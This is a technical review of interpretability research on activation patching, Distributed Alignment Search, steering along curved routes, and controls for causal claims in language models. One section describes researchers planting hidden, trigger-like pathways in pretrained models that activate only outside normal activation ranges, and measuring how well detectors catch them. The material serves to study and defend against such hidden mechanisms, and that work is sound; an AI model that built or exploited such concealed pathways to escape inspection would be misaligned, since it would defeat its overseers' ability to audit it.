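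Their example is a network that copies its input x. With its units reordered, the hidden state is (x, x, 0), and the output is the first unit plus twice the third. Only the first unit carries x to the output. The second also equals x but has no connection to the output, so they call it disconnected. The third can change the output but is 0 on every input, so they call it dormant.

Patching along (0, 1, 1), scaled to length 1, from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the state from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 3, 2), because the component along this direction is 5/√2 in the source and 1/√2 in the target. The output becomes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, the same as when patching the first unit. But patching only the second unit gives (1, 5, 0) and an output of 1, and patching only the third changes nothing because it is 0 in both runs. The direction has an effect because it combines the second unit, which differs between the inputs,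 with the third, which affects the output. Patching both units at once also gives (1, 5, 0), so the output stays at 1 even though the two units together contain the direction.

The researchers found a similar direction in GPT-2 small on the name task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use it to attend to the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 is between these two groups of heads, but patching the whole block has little effect. The researchers used DAS to find two directions that carry the position signal, one in the block's neurons and one in the residual stream after layer 8, and tested both on new names and sentence templates.

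In the table, a loss of 100% means the patch removed the model's preference for the right name, and a loss above 100% means it reversed that preference on average.

| Patched at the last token | Logit difference lost | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the block | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Part of it that can reach the residual stream | 13.5% | 0.2% |
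| Part of it that cannot | 0% | 0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part of it that the name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space have no effect on the output. The learned direction in the neurons depends on a component in those dimensions, and removing that component lowers the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. The direction in the residual stream loses little in the equivalent test and has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. When the researchers gave the block random weights, they could still find a direction in its neurons, and its effect was even stronger. The direction therefore seems to exist because of where the block is, rather than because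 of anything the block has learned to compute.

They expect similar directions in most feed-forward blocks that sit between two components communicating through the residual stream. The neurons usually preserve enough of the incoming information to provide a disconnected direction, and the output matrix can write in almost any direction, which provides a dormant one. They demonstrated the effect on only two tasks, so their evidence is partly theoretical.

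The other task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL. As before, directions that changed the city the model gave for a landmark failed when the researchers removed the directions' disconnected part or patched the whole activation. A well-known method for editing facts adds a simple correction to one block's output matrix. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 this edit acts much like an intervention along one direction, which again depends on a disconnected part. This would explain an earlier finding that edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Editing a layer can therefore change the answer even if the layer doesn't store the fact.

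### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion", arguing that the test for it would also reject the correct direction. In the copying network, the correct direction is (1, 0, 0). The part of it that can affect the output is (0.2, 0, 0.4), and patching with this vector from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

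That figure depends on the vector's length, 0.45. Makelov and colleagues describe patching the subspace that the part spans, which means first scaling the part to length 1. The output is then 5. Wu and colleagues expected scaling to widen the gap, but here it closes the gap. The misleading direction (0, 1, 1) now also passes the test with an output of 5, because the network has only one output and the part of any direction that affects it points along (1, 0, 2). The example is therefore too small for the test to distinguish good directions from bad ones. In GPT-2, the block writes 768 numbers, so the test can give different results for different directions.

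The reply is right on the more general point that even a correct direction will usually have a disconnected part, because inputs make the neurons vary in many directions, including ones that the output matrix ignores. Finding such a part is therefore not evidence of a problem. The important question is whether the effect remains when that part is removed.

Wu and colleagues also object to the measurements. DAS researchers normally report interchange accuracy, the share of patched runs in which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. For the direction in the layer 8 neurons this was 4.2%, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by a large percentage even when the model's output barely changes. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. But GPT-2 started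 far from a tie, with an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Losing 46.7% of that leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1. Several components write the position signal, so one of them could matter without changing the answer on its own.

Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return one particular answer, and many directions could do that without representing anything general.

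The two groups largely agree about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got an interchange accuracy of 4% in the layer 8 neurons and about 70% in the residual stream. Accuracy rose from 11% in the stream entering layer 8 to 69% in the stream leaving it, mostly because of the attention heads. So neither group thinks the feed-forward block carries the position signal. They disagree about whether an effect like the one in the block deserves a special name and how likely it is to mislead a careful researcher.

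A block might contain two signals that normally cancel, so patching only one disturbs the balance. Grant and colleagues give an example with the score h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄, where h₁ and h₂ are always equal in normal runs. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) scores −1. Copying only h₂ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which has the second state's score of −1, even though h₁ and h₂ together never affect the score in normal runs.

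This is the same situation as in the copying network, described with different axes. The sum h₁ + h₂ varies but has no effect on the score, so it is disconnected. The difference h₁ − h₂ would affect the score but is always 0, so it is dormant. Makelov and colleagues accept this ambiguity in their toy example. For GPT-2, they prefer the dormant description because they found directions even in a block with random weights, and exact cancellation in so many blocks would be surprising. They also treat attention heads and feed-forward blocks as separate units, since the two usually have different functions.

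Tanyel and Ayvaz's result about perpendicular parts gives a check that applies under any of the descriptions. To first order, if a direction removes 46.7% of the logit difference and its whole block has a total effect of −8%, the rest of the block must have an opposing effect. Comparing the direction's effect with the whole block's is therefore enough to reveal the problem. Published results often show a direction with a larger effect than the whole state. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state.

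*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) proposes a different safeguard, choosing subspaces whose contents are nearly independent. It argues that values from independent subspaces can be combined without producing an abnormal state. In the copying network, the direction (0, 1, 1) and the rest of the state both reveal x, so they are highly dependent and the method would not separate them. The argument holds if the subspaces are completely independent, but training only reduces dependence, so a patch could still produce combinations that the model rarely or never produces.

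### Hidden pathways planted in real models

In a normal language model, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason. To get around this, Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four pretrained models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each added unit responds to one direction in a later layer and switches on only when the value along that direction exceeds its maximum on the benchmark prompts, so the models' answers to those prompts stay the same. After each intervention, they switched the added units off. If the intervention had produced the expected answer and the answer now changed back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

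The researchers ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she". On the pronoun task, they tried to detect interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism by measuring how far the resulting states were from the nearest normal state. The detection score was between 0.21 and 0.46, below the chance level of 0.5, so these states tended to be closer to normal ones than the states from interventions that worked properly. The score never exceeded 0.62 on either task.

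Their own test instead clamps each later-layer neuron at the last token to its range in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. These high scores are partly a result of the design, since clamping nearly switches off some of the planted units. When the researchers spread a pathway over 128 neurons and kept each within its normal range, the score in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. First projecting the later activations onto nearby normal ones helped in some cases, but no version of the test was reliable for these pathways.

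The results also bear on the dispute about DAS. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that individual neurons could reveal, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mostly through those pathways. Interchange accuracy would not have exposed these successes, because they produced the expected answer. Gradient descent can settle on any direction that gives the right output, including one the model never uses.

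The researchers made the planted pathways strong, so those results don't show how often this happens in unmodified models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on the "is" or "are" task did, but only with a version of DAS applied at the last token and barred from the main directions of variation and the direction that ordinary DAS had found. Hidden pathways that depend on out-of-range neurons therefore look rare in ordinary use, though others could go undetected by working through unusual combinations of normal neuron values.

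### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The map that DAS learns is normally linear. The search for an algorithm inside a network does not require this, and some researchers want non-linear maps because some variables may have a curved representation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the map, the result carries no information. Any algorithm that solves a task can then match any network that solves it, under these conditions:

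- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer gives different inputs different states.
- In every layer, some state exists that produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Because each input has its own state, a sufficiently flexible map can act as a lookup table, assigning each state whatever variable values the algorithm needs. When a patch combines values from two inputs, the map can send the combination to a state that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The conditions guarantee that such a state exists, but not that the model ever produces it. Every intervention then gives the predicted behaviour through the map's flexibility, whether or not the network computes the algorithm.

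The experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice. On the name task, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that works out the order of the names and then picks one. With a reversible neural network as the map, interchange accuracy reached 100% in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. That seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model.

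Under the theorem, a perfect map exists, but training may not find one that works on new inputs. The learned map had low accuracy when the training and test prompts used different names, so testing on unfamiliar inputs is a useful check. The researchers recommend linear maps when there is good reason to expect a linear representation, and otherwise expect a trade-off between the map's complexity and its accuracy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing such a variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do.

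Some later work tries to rule out specific problems behind the objection. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) uses a linear map, reports its accuracy only as the margin over a baseline and a random subspace, and checks whether the learned subspace transfers to other types of problem. These precautions make an overfitted map less likely, but they do not show that the altered states are ones the network normally produces, since a linear map can also find a hidden pathway.

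### What to report

Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report any departure outside the null-space and test whether an intervention has the same effect in different contexts. They also suggest checking which ReLU units switch on under the intervention but stay off in normal runs. In their small network, this check would flag the patch in case 1 but not the one in case 2.

How much evidence is needed depends on the claim. If a researcher only wants to control a model's behaviour, a hidden pathway is acceptable as long as the effect is reliable in the contexts where the model will run, so dormant changes are the main concern. If the claim is about how the model normally works, even a perfectly reliable effect can be misleading. Grant and colleagues think large and varied test sets are enough for many practical projects, but they have no general method for deciding which off-distribution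 states are harmful. They propose a training penalty to reduce these departures, but warn that it lowers the risk of hidden pathways without removing it.

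## Interventions designed to stay near normal activations

Harmful departures from normal activations are hard to detect after an intervention, so some researchers restrict the intervention to keep activations close to those the model normally produces. Much of this work changes the path along which steering moves the activations.

### Steering along a curve

Ordinary steering from one concept to another moves the state along a straight line between two average activations. Suppose the averages for the seven days of the week lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, in calendar order. Halfway along the line from Monday to Thursday, the state is 0.22 from the centre and 0.8 from the nearest averages, those for Tuesday and Wednesday. The shorter path around the circle would pass through both of these averages.

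Manifold steering follows a curve of this kind. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activations at layer 28 of 32. They kept the 64 directions in which the activations varied most, averaged the states that shared an answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages in calendar order. Write s(u) for the point at position u on the curve, with the starting day at u₀ and the target day at u₁. As t goes from 0 to 1, the two routes are:

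straight line: (1 − t) s(u₀) + t s(u₁)

curve: s((1 − t) u₀ + t u₁)

The researchers replaced the activation with 50 points from each route, one at a time, and recorded the probability of each answer. They did the same for months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. The probability moved through neighbouring answers in order along the curve, but jumped between answers that aren't adjacent along the straight line, which the researchers call teleportation. Near the midpoint, unrelated words were sometimes more likely than any of the possible answers.

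To measure how natural the outputs were, they fitted a second curve through the model's unmodified output distributions. The distance between two distributions p and q is −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is 0 if they are identical and 0.11 for (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). The score adds up the outputs' distance from this second curve along the whole route, so a lower score means more natural outputs.

| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve |
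|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curve's score was better by a factor of 2.8 on average. The researchers also worked backwards from a path of natural outputs, searching for activations that would produce it. For days, the fitted curve explained 77% of the variation in the activations they found, compared with 42% for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 47% and 24%. The search covered only 32 of the 64 directions used to fit the curve, so it doesn't rule out activations elsewhere that produce the same outputs.

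The method also works with surfaces. In one test, the prompt was a random walk over words that the researchers had arranged in a 5 × 5 grid. Steering along either axis of the fitted surface changed one grid coordinate of the model's predictions and left the other almost unchanged. In another test, they steered a small network trained to predict video frames of a car climbing out of a valley. Steering along a straight line produced a blurred car that then jumped to its destination, while steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill.

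The researchers knew the order of the concepts in advance in all of these tests, and they left traits such as sycophancy to future work. The naturalness score measures only outputs, so a good score doesn't show that the activations were normal.

A curved route helps more when normal activations bend more strongly. On a circle, a 30° arc is only 1% longer than the straight line between its ends, but a half circle is 57% longer. *PersonaManifold* (2026) uses the ratio of the two lengths to predict when a curved route will help, and reports that the two routes nearly coincide for pairs of personas in flat regions. On artificial data with high curvature, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that its curved method deviated from the local surface about a third as much as the linear one.

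### Do normal states fill the curve?

The data fix the curve for days at only seven points, and the fitting method determines everything in between. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the stretches between the days correspond to anything in the model. They steered around the same kind of curve in the same Llama model, but at layer 2, and measured the effect at layer 28. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28 was smallest at the seven days, as activation plateaus around normal states would produce. These insensitive regions also extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

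Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother change. That layer is close to the output, and its state mostly reflects the model's next word, so the smoothness doesn't show that the model represents values between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would produce the intermediate states. They tried time of day, because late on Tuesday is close to Wednesday. In sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Tuesday", the clock time shifted the state by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Adding "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount. Steering along the curve hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train, whereas an equally large step off the curve changed it by one to two hours. In about 50,000 excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day, the states formed seven clusters with few states between them.

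A point on the fitted curve can therefore be off-distribution. The curve still has an advantage over the straight line from Monday to Thursday, because it passes close to normal states for Tuesday and Wednesday and the line passes close to neither.

### Beliefs about an average

A model's estimate of a number can vary continuously. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's prediction for the next one closely matched the distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve.

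The researchers then tried to change the model's belief about the average from 300 to 500 by adding half the difference between the mean activations for 700 and 300. The predicted average reached 500, but the predictions also became much more spread out. Moving along the fitted curve instead shifted the average and kept the spread close to 100. A related method, which combined directions from classifiers trained to recognise each average, also preserved the spread, but only between about 300 and 500.

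The straight-line intervention therefore changed two variables when the researchers meant to change one. It is less clear whether it also led to outputs the model never produces without intervention. When the numbers in an unmodified prompt switched from an average of 300 to an average of 700, the model's predictions became more spread out for about 300 tokens before settling. A wide distribution is therefore normal after a sudden switch, although it is unusual for a steady list of numbers.

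This is a separate experiment on a different task and model, but it isn't an independent replication, since eight of its nine authors also worked on the manifold steering paper.

### Learning the route from outputs

Manifold steering needs a label for each activation and the order of the labels. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to place activations in a new space, where the distance between two activations matches the distance between the output distributions they lead to. Training requires a list of the relevant words, such as the seven days of the week, but not their order or labels for individual prompts. Steering then follows the shortest path, as measured by the learned distance.

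The exact version of this distance uses the Jacobian J of the square roots of the output probabilities with respect to the activation. A small step δ has length ‖Jδ‖, so a step that barely changes the output counts as short. On the days task, the researchers computed J at every point, and the resulting routes differed from the learned ones by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. The exact calculation took about three minutes of GPU time per pair of days, compared with 30 seconds for the learned routes.

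They reran the four language tasks on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the naturalness scores:

| Task | Straight line | Labelled curve | Learned route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The learned route was the most natural for days and months but the least natural for letters and ages. It passed through only 14% of the intermediate ages, compared with 95% for the labelled curve.

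In this rerun, the labelled curve did no better than the straight line on three of the tasks, which seems to contradict Wurgaft and colleagues, but neither route steered the model well. On the days task, the model's top word was a day at only 4–5% of the points along either route, and it was the target day at the end of the route for only 29% of pairs. The learned route reached 100% and 76% on these measures. Scores for the same straight-line method also differ between the two papers by a factor of 9 to about 270. The rerun therefore shows mainly that the method is sensitive to its set-up.

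The comparison is confounded in favour of the learned route, which replaced the whole activation of 4,096 numbers, while the other two methods changed only its 64-dimensional part. When Oozeer and colleagues trained their networks on the 64-dimensional part, none of the versions they tested steered the model, whether they used distances between outputs or between activations. The advantage may come from replacing more of the activation rather than from a better route. A distance based on outputs also gives almost no weight to activation changes that don't affect the output, so it doesn't by itself keep activations normal.

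### Moving a steered state back

Stronger steering usually makes a concept more prominent and the text less fluent. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate these effects using the probabilities of two completions that differ only in the concept, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and utility is the log-odds of their total probability. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, preference is 1.1 and utility is −0.4. If stronger steering changes them to 0.06 and 0.003, preference rises to 3.0 but utility falls to −2.7, because the model is now more likely to write something else.

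In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose steadily with steering strength and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall in utility to activations leaving the normal region. A mathematical model based on this idea fits their curves well, but it assumes that leaving the region lowers utility, so the fit is only indirect evidence for their explanation.

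If the explanation is right, moving a steered state back towards normal ones should restore some fluency without losing the concept. Luo and colleagues do this with the generative model they trained on a billion activations. It is a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. In training, it receives a mixture of a real activation z₀ and noise ε,

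z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε,

and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. Following that direction backwards from pure noise produces a new activation. To correct a steered state, the researchers mix it half and half with noise (t = 0.5) and then remove the noise in 20 steps.

Suppose a model's activation is a single number that is always −1 or 1, and steering pushes it from −1 to 3. Mixing it with standard normal noise ε gives 1.5 + 0.5ε, which is almost always positive, so removing the noise moves the state to 1, a normal value with the intended sign. But an unmodified state of −1 becomes −0.5 + 0.5ε, which is positive about 16% of the time, and the same procedure then changes it to 1. More noise allows larger corrections but also erases more of what the state encoded.

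Real activations spread information over thousands of numbers, so the loss should be smaller. Luo and colleagues found that passing unmodified Llama 8B activations through the procedure raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.05, while reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder raised it by 0.20.

The correction was tested on 500 randomly chosen sparse autoencoder directions and on vectors for three personality traits, with another language model rating each text for concept strength and fluency. At the same fluency, the corrected texts expressed the concept more strongly. For example, steering towards an "evil" persona gave a fluency of 34 out of 100 both at strength 2 without the correction and at strength 3 with it. That fluency is still low, so the correction improves the trade-off between concept strength and fluency but doesn't remove it. Generative models trained with more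 compute gave better results when a smaller Llama model was steered towards positive sentiment.

The generative model handles one token at a time, without information about the surrounding text. It can therefore produce a state that is typical of web text in general but unusual for the current prompt, or inconsistent with the states at neighbouring tokens. The correction also changes parts of the activation that the steering vector left alone, so the measured effect combines the steering and the correction. This matters little for controlling a model, but it makes the effect harder to attribute to the steering direction.

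### A penalty for departures

The counterfactual latent loss changes how Distributed Alignment Search learns its directions. Ordinarily, training rewards the search only when the patched model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. Grant and colleagues add a target for the state itself. If a patch should produce a state with value u for one variable and w for another, they average the normal states that have those two values. For a patched state ĥ and target h*, the loss is

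½ ‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*),

which is lowest when the two have the same length and direction. The model's weights stay fixed, and training changes only the directions that the search finds.

In the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, giving this loss a small weight reduced the Earth Mover's Distance between patched and normal states, and the model gave the predicted answer about as often as without it. A second version of the loss applies only to the directions that hold the variables and can replace the usual training signal.

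The researchers tested the second version on artificial activations with two correlated features, one with two possible values and the other with five, plus 16 numbers of pure noise. A small network classified the ten combinations. The ordinary search gave an Earth Mover's Distance of 0.032 along the two features, and the new loss reduced it to 0.007. Accuracy on held-out classes was nearly the same, at 0.997 and 0.999. The new loss gave higher accuracy when the researchers trained on one group of classes and tested on a group with different spacing. Larger distances in training also went with lower accuracy in the new setting, accounting for 73% of the variation.

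This is good evidence that departures from normal activations can hurt transfer, but it comes from an artificial setting where the true features were known. In a language model, the targets depend on the researcher's hypothesis about which variables the model uses. The targets are also averages, which can be abnormal, like the centre of the ring in the earlier example.

### Two features that always occur together

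Keeping activations on their usual distribution can also give the wrong answer to a causal question. Suppose a state has two features whose values are always (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the output equals the first feature.

| State | Does the model produce it? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | yes | −1 |
| (1, −1) | no | 1 |

Changing only the second feature of (1, 1) moves the activation outside the normal distribution, but the output stays at 1, so the researcher correctly concludes that the second feature has no effect. An intervention that must stay within the distribution can change the second feature only by changing both features, which moves the activation to (−1, −1). The output then changes to −1, and the second feature wrongly appears to be causal.

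The methods above run into this problem in different ways. A route that visits only normal states changes both features at once. The point (1, −1) is equally far from the two normal states, so the generative model would move it to one or the other depending on the noise. The counterfactual latent loss would have no target, because no normal state has a first feature of 1 and a second feature of −1.

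A network that outputs the first feature, one that outputs the second and one that outputs their average all agree on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so no experiment limited to those states can distinguish them, however much data it uses. At (1, −1), their outputs are 1, −1 and 0.

But measurements at the abnormal state can also be misleading. Suppose the output is x₁ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1). On both normal states, the ReLU term is 0, so the output still equals the first feature. At (1, −1), the term is 1 and the output rises to 2. Changing the second feature alone now has a measured effect, but only through a pathway that is inactive on the normal states.

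When two features usually occur together, the best solution is often to find inputs that separate them. If a model has seen mostly French text about Paris, the language and the city are correlated, but an Italian prompt about the Louvre separates them. The researcher can then copy the state (1, −1) from a real input into another run. If no such input exists, the researcher has to choose between measuring the effect of changing one feature alone and the effect of moving to another normal state, and should report which one they measured.

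### Small departures and deliberate ones

An intervention that stays close to normal activations can still trigger hidden pathways, as Liu and Chen's pronoun task showed. Suppose a feature never exceeds 1 in normal runs, and a unit computes 1000 × ReLU(x − 1.01), where x is the feature's value. Raising the feature to 1.02 takes it only slightly outside its normal range but changes the unit's output from 0 to 10.

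Steering can also be effective without keeping activations in a normal state. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied prompts that show ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, and then ask for one more. Shuffling the answers among the examples hides the task. To restore it, the researchers added a vector at one layer, built from attention-head outputs on correct prompts. In the Qwen model they tested, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the activations on correct and shuffled prompts, and it achieved 54% of the effect of copying the correct activations into that layer and every later one. In the Llama model, the vector was 26 times as long as the typical difference and achieved 82% of the effect.

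Copying the correct activation into that one layer achieved less than 2% of this effect, although the model normally produces that activation for the task. Scaling the vector down to a natural size was similarly ineffective. The researchers chose settings where steering worked well, so the result may not be typical. In those settings, requiring interventions to stay near normal activations would have removed nearly all of the control.

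Shih and colleagues propose testing whether later computation uses an edited state as it would use a normal one. They trained language models to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one, then edited the internal state at the written token without changing the text. In the two versions of the task, the models applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, and changing the next move changed the result accordingly. This supports the claim that the edit changed the stored state, whether or not the edited vector was close to a normal one.

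Researchers sometimes need to put a network into abnormal states deliberately, to search for hidden pathways or to check that a direction has no effect.

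## Controls that show a behavioural effect was measured

Many experiments are less conclusive than Shih and colleagues' test of edited states, because they either measure something other than behaviour or do not show what caused the behaviour to change.

### From readouts to sampled text

Experiments on activations usually record one of four things. The table orders them from the furthest from behaviour to the nearest.

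| What the researcher records | What a claim about behaviour must still assume |
|---|---|
| A probe or lens readout from an unmodified run | The model uses the information it contains |
| A gradient or averaged Jacobian | The slope predicts the effect of a change of realistic size |
| The change in next-token scores after an intervention | The shift changes the text the model goes on to write, and the altered state can stand in for a normal one |
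| The change in sampled text after an intervention | The named representation caused the change, rather than general damage or chance |

A large change in scores may have little effect on the text. Suppose steering raises the probability that a reply opens with a refusal from 0.1% to 1%. The log-probability rises by 2.3 nats (natural-log units), but 99% of replies still open with something else. Small shifts can add up, however, because each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next. If an edit gives each token a 1% chance of sending the reply in a new direction, it will redirect about 87% of 200-token replies.

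Behavioural claims are about sampled text, but researchers who record that text still need controls. A model that has lost the ability to reason may also stop refusing or start giving wrong answers, regardless of which direction the researcher removed.

### A study of irrelevant physics details

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, combined several of these kinds of evidence and ran unusually many controls to test whether a model's confidence in the answer to a physics problem depends on irrelevant details. They built 155 families of four prompts that differ only in one such detail. In one family, the model has to give the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and only the laboratory's floor area changes (10, 20, 40 or 80 m²). A computer algebra program certifies that the answer is the same for all four prompts.

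A prompt family's sensitivity, S, is the largest fall in the log-probability of the right answer between the first prompt and any of the others. A family counts as sensitive if S is at least 0.5 nats; a fall of 0.5 nats divides the right answer's probability by about 1.65. Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive on 70 of the 140 labelled families.

S belongs in the third row of the table. The researchers feed the right answer to the model and read off its probability, so S can be large even if the model would never write that answer. In one family, the right answer is a torque of 6.928 N·m and the irrelevant detail is another torque, which is 6.9 N·m in one of the prompts. The log-probability fell from −45.5 to −55.6, but both probabilities are practically zero, and the model's own answers were wrong on all four prompts.

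A probe, a classifier trained on the layer 18 activations, picked out the sensitive families with a score of 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that used only the model's uncertainty about the next token scored 0.73, and the panel was too small to show whether the probe was better.

To find out what causes the sensitivity, the researchers knocked out attention heads on 20 strongly sensitive families in which the irrelevant quantity has the same unit as the answer. They computed the recovery, which is the reduction in S divided by the original S, so a recovery of 1 means the fall in confidence has disappeared. Knocking out four heads in layer 16 gave a mean recovery of 1.870, and knocking out head 11 alone gave 1.848.

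The ideal recovery is 1, because a perfect solver would show no difference when the irrelevant detail changes. If S is 2 nats, a recovery of 1.848 changes it to −1.7, so the right answer is now 1.7 nats more likely when the detail changes. The knockout has therefore mostly reversed the model's dependence on the detail, although Mishra and colleagues describe it as cancelling the sensitivity. They also report a mean of 0.969 for the four heads with each family's recovery capped at 1, which hides the reversal.

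### Random changes, wrong places and other donors

Each control tests a different rival explanation for the effect of head 11.

| Intervention | Mean recovery | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Knocking out head 11 in layer 16 | 1.848 | |
| Random changes of equal size in layer 16 | 0.021 | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |
| A knockout in layer 10 | 0.374 | Removing heads anywhere has the effect |
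| Activations from an unrelated family | −0.037 | Any foreign activations have the effect |
| Activations from a family with the same answer | 0.405 | The effect depends on the answer, not on the irrelevant detail |
| Activations from a family with an irrelevant detail but no sensitivity | 0.590 | The effect comes from replacing one irrelevant detail with another |

The random changes show that layer 16 isn't simply fragile. This control is fairly easy to pass, because real activations vary little in most random directions, as Lee and Heimersheim found in GPT-2, and a model may ignore changes in those directions. A harder control is to change the activations along a direction that the model uses for something else.

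The researchers drew twenty random changes per family. With twenty controls, a rank test cannot give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048, because an intervention no different from the random ones would still rank first by chance one time in 21. The size of its lead does not affect the p-value. The knockout beat the random changes in all 20 families, but this adds less evidence than it seems to if the same 21 interventions are compared in every family. Reaching a p-value of 0.01 takes 99 random controls. A researcher who tests 100 heads and reports the best one should divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by 100, and reaching the resulting 0.0005 takes 1,999 controls. Here, the gap between 1.848 and 0.021 is stronger evidence than any p-value that twenty controls could produce.

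The wrong-site control recovered 0.374, about a fifth of the main effect, so part of the recovery may come from removing heads in general. Mishra and colleagues also knocked out head 11 in the neighbouring layers. The recovery was 0.540 in layer 15 and −0.049 in layer 17, and they conclude that the effect is confined to one layer. But heads that share a number across layers are otherwise unrelated, so the test shows only that two other heads matter less. Other heads in layers 15 and 17, or other parts of those layers, may still play a part. Self-repair could also make a head at another site look unimportant.

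The unrelated-donor result is harder to interpret. Mishra and colleagues expected no recovery and found none. But inserting another problem's activations should also remove whatever head 11 was writing about the irrelevant detail, as resample ablation does. If that signal caused the fall in confidence, and the donor's activations went into the same head, the swap should have reduced the fall. It may not have done so because the effect depends on what replaces the head's output as well as on what the knockout removes, which would be consistent with the overshoot.

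They compare the 0.590 from the insensitive donor with the 1.848 from head 11 and attribute the difference, 68% of head 11's effect, specifically to sensitivity. This subtraction assumes that the general and specific parts of the effect are additive, which may not be true in a network with interactions.

### Strength, new prompts and general ability

An intervention tested at a single strength may work only at that strength, or only because it is strong enough to break the model. Mishra and colleagues added the probe's direction to 30 insensitive families at increasing strengths and counted how many became sensitive:

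| Strength | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families over the threshold | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 37% |

The steady rise is some evidence that the direction matters. But even at twice the probe's scale, 63% of the families stayed below the threshold, and the mean S reached only 0.05 nats. Copying activations from sensitive families raised S by 3.56 nats on average, so the probe's direction is at most a small part of what makes a family sensitive.

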